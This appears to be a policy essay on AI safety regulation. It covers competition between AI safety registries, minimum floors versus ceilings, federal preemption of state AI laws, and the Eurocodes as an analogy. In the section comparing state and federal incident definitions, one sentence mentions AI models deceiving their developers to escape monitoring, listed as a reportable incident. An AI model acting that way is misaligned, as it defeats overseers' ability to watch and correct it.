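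The havens averaged about 1,000 residents each, in a sample of 6,751 municipalities, so they may have been too small for many other towns to watch. Hebous and Keen also caution that towns differ from countries, partly because a town's residents seldom own the firms it taxes. With only a handful of AI registries, each would be a more serious rival to the others, so a response like the one in the model is more likely.

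### When the floor becomes the norm

Critics of minimum standards worry that everyone will treat the minimum as sufficient. In the registry model, this would mean that the floor changes registry 1's preferred score, the one it would choose if it had no rival. With a floor of 5, registry 1 chooses 5.5 because its preferred score is still 8. If the floor lowers that preferred score to 7 or less, registry 1 joins registry 2 at 5.

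A fixed minimum could weaken stricter registries through liability law. A developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to choose a strict registry, since it can later show a court that it took more care than the law required. But if the law gives every developer that meets the minimum a safe harbour, or protection from being sued, a stricter registry's approval adds nothing in court. That registry then has fewer willing customers and less reason to stay strict. American courts, however, generally accept compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof of it, which leaves developers some reason to exceed the minimum.

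The floor can also become a focal point, a number that people settle on because they expect others to. *Yardstick Competition and Partial Coordination* (Buettner, 2015) found that large fractions of German municipalities, and a majority in some states, set identical business tax rates, a pattern that federal and state institutions didn't account for. One possible explanation is that voters judge their own government by comparing it with others, so an official with an unusual rate has to justify it. An AI registry would face the same problem with a misuse cap. Nobody knows whether 0.5% or 1.5% is right, and a registry has to defend its number to developers unless it picks the official one. But in the misuse example the central standard has a default of 1% and a floor of 2%, so registries that want a number they don't have to defend would probably cluster at the default rather than the floor.

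A floor may also reduce political pressure. Legislators who have just passed a national minimum can tell campaigners that they have dealt with the problem, and journalists stop covering it. This matters most where a registry is strict because of public alarm, and where the public can't easily see whether the danger remains. People notice dirty air every day, but they would not notice a model that is slightly too likely to help with a weapon until somebody used the weapon.

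How much damage the norm does depends on whether the registries were racing before it. If they were racing, they were at 4.67 and 3.33, and a norm of 5 makes both stricter. If they weren't racing, they were at 8 and 4, and the same norm lowers registry 1 by three points and raises registry 2 by one. Even that might be worthwhile for a misuse cap if admission by any registry opens the whole market, because the laxest registry then determines what reaches the public. Moving that registry from 4 to 5 may matter more than anything registry 1 does.

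### Floors in air pollution and taxes

American air pollution rules have had federal minimums since 1970, long enough to see whether states settle at the minimum. In 2001 the political scientist Matthew Potoski published a survey of state clean air programmes, which found that many states exceeded federal standards in a wide range of programmes. States strengthened their programmes in response to citizens' demands, and Potoski found no sign that they weakened them under economic pressure. This is good evidence that a minimum doesn't always end political pressure for stricter rules, though it can't show how strict those states would have been without one.

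Competition may even have encouraged some of this. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes Konisky suggesting that states trying to attract service industries advertise a clean environment much as they advertise good schools. An AI registry might likewise attract developers who want to reassure cautious customers, such as hospitals. But Potoski's finding covers what states required, and Konisky and Woods found race-like responses in how states enforced federal air and surface mining rules over 35 years.

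European sales taxes are also well above their floor. Since 1993, EU countries have had to charge a standard rate of value added tax of at least 15%, a minimum meant to limit cross-border shopping. WiredGov's *VAT minimum standard rate set permanently at 15%* (2018) reports that the EU's Council made the minimum permanent that year. According to the Tax Foundation, Luxembourg has the lowest standard rate, 17%, and the average is 21.9%. The European Union's *VAT rules and rates* lists Hungary's rate as 27%.

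This is weaker evidence than it looks. A government that raises its VAT rate collects more money from everyone who still shops at home, so it has a strong reason to exceed the minimum, whereas a registry that tightens its misuse cap collects nothing extra and may lose fees. The standard rate also overstates what shoppers pay. The European Commission (2025) notes that countries may charge reduced rates of 5% or more on goods such as books and medicines, and may add a "super-reduced" rate below 5%, such as France's 2.1%.

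The global minimum tax on corporate profits is closer to the registry case, since countries do compete for mobile profits by charging less. In October 2021, 136 members of an international negotiating group agreed on a minimum effective rate of 15%. Ireland, which charged 12.5%, announced that it would raise its rate to 15% for the multinationals the agreement covers. It had little reason to keep the lower rate, because another country could then collect the difference. Ireland's decision fits the easier part of the prediction, that jurisdictions below the minimum will move up to it. Whether high-tax countries will also raise their rates is much less certain, and has so far been studied mostly with models.

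*A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (Haufler and Kato, 2024) models how tax havens would treat small multinationals, since the minimum tax applies only to large ones. When the minimum is low, havens charge every multinational the minimum rate. As it rises, first the havens and then the non-haven country start offering small multinationals a lower rate. AI laws also tend to cover only the largest developers or models, so registries that could no longer compete for those might compete for developers just below the threshold. This would matter more as smaller models became capable of serious harm.

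In another model, Johannesen finds that a minimum tax too low to end profit shifting has mixed effects on countries that are not havens, partly because their firms pay more to haven governments. The net effect on these countries is clearly positive once the minimum is high enough to stop profit shifting altogether. The extra payments have no close equivalent in AI, since a stricter test does not bring a registry money. But developers would still have a reason to move if the floor left a large gap between registries.

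Clustering at the floor would not by itself prove that the floor had become a ceiling, though critics will probably say so if most countries eventually settle at 15%. In the registry model, any floor of 6 or more puts both registries exactly on it, and both are much stricter than they were during the race. A registry may also sit at the floor because it would otherwise have chosen a laxer setting, which is what a floor is meant to prevent. Two registries at 5 could have come up from 4.67 and 3.33, or one of them could have come down from 8. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the settings from before the floor, or a comparison group like the more distant German municipalities. Loosening by jurisdictions that used to be strict would be the sign that the floor had failed.

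### A floor under only part of the supply chain

A floor that applies to the wrong companies can also reduce safety, even when no registries are competing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator and two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the generalist decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. Either company can walk away, and then both get nothing.

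Customers pay more for a safer product, and safety becomes more expensive the more of it a company adds. In the simplest example, the companies split the revenue equally and every cost and revenue figure is 1. If the generalist brings safety to β₀ and the specialist raises it to β₁, their profits are:

generalist: ½β₁ − β₀²

specialist: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because beyond that point another unit costs more than the half unit of revenue it brings. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

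If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49 and asks nothing of the generalist, and the split stays equal, the generalist can spend nothing on safety because the specialist must bring the product up to 0.49 anyway. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245. The specialist pays for all the safety investment and earns only 0.005, but that is better than walking away. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without any rule. A floor of 0.38 lowers safety further, to 0.38, because the generalist still gains by spending nothing. If the floor is below 0.375, the generalist prefers to keep investing and the floor has no effect.

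In the paper's version of the example, the companies renegotiate the split when the rule changes. The generalist takes almost 88% of the revenue and still does half the safety work, but the product's safety level again ends up at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor below the unregulated safety level backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. A floor at or above that level can't backfire, because the finished product has to meet it.

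Floors on both companies can work much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. An informal promise would not achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would save money by doing less than it promised. The floors solve the same problem as in the prisoner's dilemma, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

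These results depend on customers paying for safety and on the regulator measuring it perfectly. The first assumption is doubtful for the misuse cap, because a dangerous model mostly endangers people who are not its customers. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company would provide any without a rule, so a weak floor would have no voluntary safety to reduce. The proof also covers only one specialist. In an illustration with three, a floor that applies only to specialists backfires for two of them.

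The generalist cuts back because the floor guarantees the specialist's work. Registry 1 loosens for a similar reason when it moves first and a floor guarantees registry 2's setting. A central standard would be open to this problem if it let registries set safety minimums for companies that build medical or legal applications but left out the models those applications run on. The California and New York laws avoid this mistake because they directly regulate the developers of the most powerful models.

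## Floor or ceiling: whether states may be stricter than the centre

American states already write their own AI laws, so if Congress passes a national one, it has to decide what happens to them. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. This displacement of state law is called *preemption*. Congress can order it in the text of a statute, and courts can infer it when federal rules cover a whole subject or when a state law obstructs them.

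Floor preemption overrides laxer state laws but leaves stricter ones in force, while ceiling preemption overrides the stricter ones. A federal law that does both gives every state the same standard. Glicksman and Levy (2007) explain in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation* that almost any federal safety rule acts as a floor. Suppose federal law limits a factory to 10 tonnes of soot a year and state law allows 20. A factory that emits 15 tonnes breaks federal law even though it complies with state law. A ceiling is harder to justify, because a factory that meets a state limit of 5 tonnes also meets the federal limit of 10.

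Most preemptive laws also have a *savings clause*, which lists the state laws that survive. It might preserve ordinary negligence suits, or every state law that protects children.

Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that federal floors and ceilings have very different effects on who can correct a mistake. Regulators work with old information, put off difficult decisions and sometimes come to serve the industry they supervise. If a federal floor is too low for one of these reasons, a state or a court hearing a negligence case can go beyond it. A ceiling makes the federal decision final, which is why Buzbee calls it a "unitary federal choice".

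Defenders of ceilings argue that companies need rules that states cannot tighten so that they can plan. That is reasonable where the right standard changes slowly, but under a ceiling only the federal government could replace an outdated misuse test for AI models. The FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce official to review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, but this helps only if the official acts on the review.

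### What a ceiling is for

A ceiling does not stop a race to the laxest setting. In the registry model, competition takes the two registries to scores of 4.67 and 3.33. A ceiling of 6 changes neither, since both are already below it. A ceiling of 4 makes things worse, because registry 1 has to drop to 4 and registry 2, though already below the ceiling, responds by dropping to 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

A floor of 5 and a single compulsory score of 5 would both end the race, but the floor would leave registry 1 at 5.5. The compulsory score also acts as a ceiling, and its only additional effect would be to lower registry 1 by half a point.

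The case for a ceiling must therefore rest on something other than laxity. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) found that when Congress preempted state law on earlier technologies, it usually wanted to stop conflicting laws from splitting a national industry, to restrain a state whose rules were spreading to the rest of the country, or to use federal expertise. In aviation, the concern was conflicting laws. Airlines could hardly fly under different traffic rules in each state they crossed, so in 1958 Congress created a single federal system for the country's airspace.

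A strict state can burden people who never elected its legislators. If California required six months of testing before any release, developers might delay the release everywhere, including in Texas. California's legislators would have little reason to consider the effect on Texans. A lax registry creates a similar problem when it exposes foreigners to a dangerous model.

Congress acted on this worry over genetically modified food. Vermont passed a law requiring labels in 2014, and less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a bill that replaced it with a much weaker federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress moved quickly less because of Vermont's law alone than because other states were likely to follow. About half the states had similar proposals pending, while most experts saw no additional risk in the food. By that standard, they found no AI law in September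 2025 that justified the same treatment. Colorado's law on AI in decisions about jobs, housing and similar matters came closest, but no other state had copied it.

Federal expertise is a good argument for a federal rule but a weaker one for barring states from setting stricter rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the federal government has far more capacity than any state to write and run technical regulation, and that it should start building this capacity for AI now. It could do so while states kept stricter laws.

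### Two standards for cars

Congress can override state rules and still make an exception for one state, as it did with car emissions. In the early 1960s, smog over Los Angeles led California to issue the country's first limits on car emissions. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, carmakers first opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case. They asked for a national standard only when New York, Pennsylvania and others began to consider limits too. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on car emissions but let California, which already had its own, apply for a *waiver*, or federal permission to keep them.

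Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has also let other states adopt California's standards, as long as they copy them exactly. They may not write their own, so a carmaker faces at most two sets of rules, the federal floor and California's stricter standards. More than a dozen states have chosen California's for at least some vehicles.

The industry has operated under this arrangement for half a century, which weakens the claim that a national industry can't tolerate any variation. The arrangement also lends some support to companies that fear many different rules. Congress could copy it for AI by setting a 15-day deadline for incident reports and letting states choose 72 hours instead, but nothing in between.

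The waiver has proved fragile. The Environmental Protection Agency decides whether to grant each one. The first Trump administration withdrew part of a waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025 President Trump signed three congressional resolutions that cancelled more recent waivers. One of these had allowed California to phase out sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and the other two covered trucks. The law behind the resolutions forbids the agency to issue substantially the same waiver again without new legislation. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that the waivers were not agency rules and that Congress had cancelled them with a procedure meant only for such rules.

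The resolutions left the waiver provision and California's older waivers in place. But they show how much a state's freedom to be stricter depends on how the law grants it. California has to ask the federal government for permission for each new set of standards, and a hostile administration can refuse. Under a savings clause that protects every stricter state law, states would need no such permission, though Congress could still repeal the clause.

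### Federal proposals for AI

The first serious attempt at AI preemption came in 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have imposed a ceiling on the states without a federal standard to replace their laws. The Senate removed a ten-year version of the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that only the Justice Department met the order's March deadline. By late June the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws, so the threat to withhold broadband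 money did not yet apply to any specific state.

The task force did have one success. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's law, and two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and legislators later replaced the law with a less demanding one. Jung doubts that lawsuits can do much more, because each deals with one law and the challenger has to show that law is unlawful.

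In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan had already faced considerable opposition over preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. States could still enforce laws about what happens after a model's release, as well as general laws such as those on civil rights and product liability.

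*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, distinguishes laws that the draft would "federalize" from those it would preempt. The first group contains the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced AI, whose main duties would become national. The second contains a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The distinction matters politically, but in either case states would lose the power to enforce their own version. They could instead help enforce the federal one.

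Bullock considered the draft's federal rules the best yet proposed but thought the draft would do more harm than good, mostly because of the phrase "specifically regulating". Courts have tended to look at what a state law does rather than how legislators worded it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which was a federal matter. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots for children could be struck down if a developer could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. As AI became more dangerous, legislators might want much stronger rules in 2028 than they could pass in 2026, and the draft would prevent them from passing those rules.

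*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which followed in July, has a narrower clause than the June one. Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about what they disclose, who audits them and what incidents they report, but only where the obligations concern catastrophic risk or serious safety incidents. States keep their laws on protecting children, on their own use of AI and on companies that use AI systems without developing them. Unlike the June clause, section 9 has no expiry date.

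The word "new" is ambiguous. California's law is already in force, so a court might decide that the duties it imposes are not new. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, which suggests that "new" means anything beyond what the federal act requires.

Section 9 also seems to leave a gap. A state that banned the release of any model with a misuse rate above 0.5% would not be regulating disclosure, audits or incident reports. But it could not require an outside body to certify the result, because Section 9 lists that. Read literally, the section might let a state set a strict cap but not make developers prove that they meet it. A court could well read it more broadly.

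The bill also displaces state liability law, which bears on Buzbee's point about courts. It protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, under state or federal law, over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. So a state could not offer its residents an easier route to compensation from a careless verifier.

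The narrower clause won over some critics. Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but still wanted changes.

Senators were meanwhile negotiating a different bill. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes September talks between Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes and let the government block unsafe releases. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text.

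Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in June for reading preemption narrowly and resolving doubts in the states' favour. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that would override some state laws. After safety advocates criticised the bill, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording because it was not precise enough.

The House proposals then moved towards a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would preserve state laws more protective than the bill. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to provide safety frameworks and incident reports. In the Office of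 Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican, says it leaves room for Utah to add safeguards.

Neither proposal is law. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### California, New York and Illinois

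The three state laws have much the same structure, so their settings are fairly easy to compare. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with the June draft.

| Setting | California | New York | Illinois | June federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
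| Outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, by a federally licensed verifier |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Filing ownership details with the government | No | Yes | Yes | No |

For ordinary incidents, the June draft would have replaced the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois with California's 15 days. Under a floor, the two states could keep their shorter deadline.

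So far these settings have mostly become stricter with each new law. California's came first, in 2025. New York followed with a deadline one-fifth as long and larger fines for repeat violations. Illinois then matched both and added annual audits, which begin in 2028. No state has tried to attract developers with a weaker law.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what competing registries would do, since a developer can't escape these laws by moving. The sample is also only three laws, and legislators who support AI safety passed all of them within about a year. They could have produced the same pattern for reasons unrelated to the other states' settings.

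State legislatures weakened other proposals. The New York bill under debate in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. The final law instead requires disclosure, as California's does. Virginia considered licensing independent verifiers but settled for a study. Texas cut back a broad bill on AI discrimination before passing it, and Colorado replaced its law after the federal lawsuit.

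None of these retreats is clear evidence of a race. Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the law from the start, and legislators had postponed it before anyone sued. Legislators may also have worried about losing companies to other states, but a federal challenge and the governor's dislike of the law are enough to explain the change.

Illinois's law is stricter than California's on paper, but its audit requirement gives another reason to doubt that it will be much stricter in practice. The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but Bullock notes that it gives no agency explicit power to define these requirements. Developers also choose and pay their auditors.

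### Fifty rulebooks or one

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act originally presented it as a way to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", as *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, puts it. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. The group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

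About $561 billion of the $600 billion estimate is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The number of state laws is also a poor guide to the rules that developers of advanced models face. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that most of the 107 AI laws states passed in 2024 were narrow. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and seventeen dealt with political advertising. Section 9 would leave laws like these in place, so it could not deliver the $600 billion even if the estimate were right.

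A better argument for federal rules rests on how companies build and sell models. Training a model costs a great deal, serving another customer costs much less, and a developer sells roughly the same model in every state. A state rule that changes the model therefore imposes its cost on the whole national market, while few states have local conditions that call for a different model. Fu and Phillips-Robins thus see a stronger case for federal rules on developing models than on using AI in schools or hospitals.

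How much this matters depends on whether a developer can satisfy all the laws with the same work. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline, so the second deadline adds little more than another form. If ten states each required their own six-week test, the company would have to pay for ten tests. The present laws look much more like the first case. Twenty or thirty laws could look like the second, and companies are understandably reluctant to wait to find out.

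Supporters of a floor worry that Congress will trade strong state laws for a weak federal one. Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In September 2026, her group and 19 other organisations signed a letter asking the Senate for binding federal standards and independent audits, with states free to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, so support for a floor extends beyond people who work on AI risk.

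History supports their argument in one respect. States have found AI laws much easier to pass than Congress has, and New York's and Illinois's laws built on California's. If Congress had imposed California's settings as a ceiling in 2025, neither state could have shortened the deadline or required audits.

A floor makes it harder for the coalition to win companies over, because it gives them less reason to support any federal law. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from earlier cases that Congress usually acts when companies fear many state rules more than one federal rule. A floor leaves the state rules in place and adds the federal one. Companies might fight such a bill, but might accept quite demanding federal standards if these were the only ones.

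In the registry model, if industry accepted a compulsory score of 6 in exchange for a ceiling at the same level, both registries would be stricter than under a floor of 5. Bullock thought a similar trade would be reasonable for real laws, with states giving up their rules on transparency, audits and incident reports in return for strong federal rules on those same subjects.

The bargain looks worse with time. If a score of 6 proves too lax two years later, states under a ceiling can't raise theirs, and the companies that accepted it will probably resist changing it. An expiry date, like the three years in the June draft, reduces this risk because Congress must revisit the subject or let the states act again. Three years is still a long time in AI. A ceiling that expired after one year would protect states better, but it would give companies little of the certainty they wanted from the bargain.

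### Deciding which law is stricter

If a floor leaves "more protective" state laws in force, somebody has to decide which laws those are. This is easy when comparing deadlines but difficult when two laws differ in kind.

Even for fines, which law is stricter depends on how a developer breaks it. If a developer failed to publish a required document for 30 days, the June draft would allow a fine of up to $30 million, because each day counts as a separate violation. California's law would limit the fine to $1 million if a court treated the failure as a single violation. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day, so a court that found many violations on the same day could impose a larger fine than the draft would allow.

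The definitions of a serious incident create a similar problem. The June draft did not require actual harm before a developer had to report, so it covered some near misses that the state laws did not. It also left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, so some cases of deception would have been reportable only under the state laws. The FRONTIER Act later added deception to the federal list, which removed part of the difference.

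Congress lets California set its own car emission standards, but at first the state had to show that they were stricter than the federal ones. In the 1970s California wanted a very tight limit on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, but the available technology made it hard for a car to meet both that limit and the federal one on carbon monoxide. In 1977 Congress changed the test so that California's standards have to be at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate". The state can now be laxer on one pollutant if it is strict enough on others.

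That works well enough for cars because the same agency has measured both pollutants for decades. A comparable test for AI would have to weigh, for example, a shorter reporting deadline against weaker audits, and nobody knows how many days of delay a good audit makes up for. A state that wanted to attract developers could offer lenient audits and claim that its 24-hour deadline made it stricter overall.

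The comparison is necessary for cars because a car that meets California's standards counts as meeting the federal ones too. Congress could avoid most of this problem for AI by having state laws add to federal law rather than replace it. A developer would then report near misses to the federal government and deception to New York, and no court would have to decide which law was stricter. A weak state law would do no harm because developers would still have to follow the federal one.

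Some conflicts would remain. The FRONTIER Act lets developers remove details from published reports if publishing them would endanger public safety. A state might require full publication so that outside scientists could check the results. If the report described how a model had helped with a pathogen, the state's rule would help outsiders scrutinise the developer, but it would also make the pathogen easier to produce. A court deciding whether that rule was "more protective" would have to judge which danger mattered more.

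Sometimes neither test is stricter for every model. Suppose the federal government allows dangerous answers to at most 1% of a list of 1,000 prompts, and a state allows them on at most 0.5% of a different list of 1,000. A model that gives dangerous help on 15 of the federal prompts and 4 of the state's would fail the federal test and pass the state one. The model would stay off the market if both tests applied, but it could be sold if the law let the state's test replace the federal one because 0.5% looks stricter.

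## National choices permitted in technical standards

Since about 2010, European countries have designed buildings under the Eurocodes, a common set of safety standards that lets each country choose many of the values. Researchers have counted how often countries depart from the recommended values. European rules on electrical goods, children's data and now AI also leave some choices to each country, but limit them in different ways.

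### Open values in the Eurocodes

The ten Eurocodes, in 58 parts, cover loads such as snow and wind, the main building materials, foundations and earthquakes. Sousa, Dimova and colleagues (2019), in *State of harmonised use of the Eurocodes*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, counted 1,506 places where the Eurocodes leave a choice to each country. Engineers call these nationally determined parameters.

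Only 566 of the parameters that the Eurocodes leave to each country have numerical values. For the others, a country chooses a method of calculation, fills in a table or supplies a map of its earthquake zones, and for 249 it decides whether an optional annex applies. The Eurocodes recommend a default for 839 parameters. Each country publishes its choices in a *national annex* to its own edition of the standard. Engineers must use the annex of the country where the building will stand, wherever their firm is based.

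A country may justify departing from a recommended value by citing local conditions, such as climate, or a specific level of protection. The second reason is very broad, because the European Commission accepts that each country decides how safe its buildings should be. For example, a country that wants cheaper beams can say it has chosen a different level of protection.

*Eurocodes Database for Nationally Determined Parameters* (Mehr, Altinyollar and colleagues, 2007) describes a central database where countries report their choices and are asked to explain each departure from the recommended value. The Commission can then ask a country to move closer to that value. But these rules come from a Commission recommendation, which is not binding in EU law.

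### How often countries depart

By November 2018, thirty countries had reported 16,089 choices for parameters with a recommended value, and in 73% of cases they had accepted it. The rate had been 75% in 2014, when the database held fewer choices, so there is no sign of a rapid shift away from the recommended values.

Lithuania accepted 94% of the recommended values and Slovenia 91%, while France accepted 53% and the United Kingdom, then still an EU member, 47%. Acceptance also varied by subject. It was 83% for steel structures, 54% for the code that contains the basic safety factors, and 50% for foundations, where national practices vary widely.

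Sousa and colleagues think the countries with the lowest acceptance rates mostly wanted to keep their own design traditions. The pattern across materials supports this. The United Kingdom accepted 9% of the recommended values for masonry but 77% for structures that combine steel and concrete, where national traditions are weaker. Denmark accepted 7% for timber. Tradition is not on the list of acceptable reasons, which suggests that the list has not restrained countries much.

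Comparing maps across borders is another way to check the official reasons. Earthquake maps often change at a border even though the ground does not. On one stretch of the border between Greece and Bulgaria, Greek engineers design for a ground acceleration of 0.24 g (24% of the acceleration due to gravity), while Bulgarian engineers nearby design for 0.15 g. The countries drew up their maps at different times, which may explain part of the gap. Finland and Sweden, by contrast, adopted matching temperature maps.

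### One safety factor in several countries

Engineers use *partial factors* to allow for weak materials and unexpectedly heavy loads. They divide the strength of a material by one factor and multiply the loads by others. The design passes if the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load.

One of these factors, written γM2, applies to steel that could snap under tension, such as a bar weakened by bolt holes. The recommended value is 1.25. Oasys' *EN 1993 National Annexes*, a guide from an engineering software company, lists 1.25 for Germany, France and the Netherlands and 1.10 for the United Kingdom. The Danish Authority of Social Services and Housing's *National Annex to Eurocode 3* (2019) sets 1.35 in ordinary cases and treats this kind of failure as one that comes without warning.

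If a bar would snap at 1,000 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 100 tonnes, the recommended factor lets an engineer count on 1,000 ÷ 1.25 = 800 kilonewtons. The British factor allows 909 kilonewtons and the Danish factor 741. On this evidence, Denmark is stricter than the United Kingdom.

Some countries depart from the recommended load factors, which are 1.35 for permanent loads, mainly the weight of the building itself, and 1.5 for variable loads such as people and furniture. SCIA's *Theoretical Background National Annexes to EN 1990* (2017), another software guide, shows that Denmark multiplies permanent loads by 1.0 when it applies 1.5 to variable loads. The Dutch factor for permanent loads in the same check is about 1.2.

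Now suppose a bar in an ordinary building has to carry 1,000 kilonewtons, half of it permanent and half variable. Under the recommended values it needs a strength of 1.25 × (1.35 × 500 + 1.5 × 500) = 1,781 kilonewtons. The other countries' factors give:

| Country | Steel factor | Permanent load factor | Variable load factor | Strength needed (kilonewtons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France (recommended values) | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 1,781 |
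| Denmark | 1.35 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1,688 |
| Netherlands | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1,688 |
| United Kingdom | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 1,568 |

Denmark has the strictest steel factor in the table but requires a weaker bar than Germany. It requires the same bar as the Netherlands, although the two countries chose different factors for both the steel and the permanent load. The order also depends on the building. If 800 of the 1,000 kilonewtons were variable load, Denmark would require a stronger bar than Germany, at 1,890 kilonewtons compared with 1,838.

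An AI registry could cause the same confusion with far fewer settings. If it chose a strict cap on dangerous answers but a lax limit on something else that affects the same risk, anyone who compared registries by their caps would rank it too high.

### Whether departures run lax or strict

Acceptance rates show how often countries depart from the recommended values but not in which direction. Finding the direction requires combining all the factors that affect the same part of a building. Markova, Sousa and colleagues did this in *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs selected by EU* for twenty countries and nine parts, including beams, columns and walls of different materials.

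They expressed the results as a *reliability index*, which is higher when failure is less likely. The target for an ordinary building is 3.8, which corresponds to a calculated chance of failure of about 1 in 14,000 over fifty years. For concert halls and sports facilities it is 4.3, or about 1 in 117,000.

When national choices change how safe a steel column is in an ordinary building, they usually make it less safe. In an office with a typical mix of loads, a column designed with the recommended values scores 4.9. Ten of the twenty countries get the same score, nine get a lower one and only Bulgaria gets a higher one. The split is the same for homes and more even for concert halls, where five countries score below the recommended design and four score above it.

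Most of the lower scores are less worrying than they sound. All nine countries still reach the target of 3.8 for the office column, so they have only used up a margin of safety that the recommended values left above it. Revesz similarly argued that relaxing an American pollution standard can be an improvement if it was too strict to begin with. Other designs miss the target. With a typical mix of loads, the lowest score is 2.9, or about a 1 in 500 chance of failure, for a steel and concrete floor slab in Latvian churches and theatres. Some designs that follow the recommended values also miss it, such as timber beams in concert halls. Markova and colleagues judge overall safety to be generally good, partly because a whole structure is normally more reliable than any single part.

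The column also shows that a country's acceptance rate is a poor guide to safety, because a few departures on important factors can matter more than hundreds of minor ones. Lithuania accepted more of the recommended values than any other country with a nearly complete record, yet it has the lowest score for the office column, 3.8. It also allows a second way of combining loads, which lowers the score to 3.3. The United Kingdom had the lowest acceptance rate and scores 4.9, the same as the recommended design.

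Even a choice that looks plainly lax can be hard to judge. The Eurocodes recommend designing ordinary buildings to survive an earthquake with a 10% chance of occurring in fifty years. Hungary kept that figure, while Romania chose a weaker earthquake, with a 39% chance. But along their shared border, engineers must allow for ground acceleration of up to 0.20 g in Romania and 0.10 to 0.12 g in Hungary. Some Romanian towns may therefore have stricter rules than their Hungarian neighbours.

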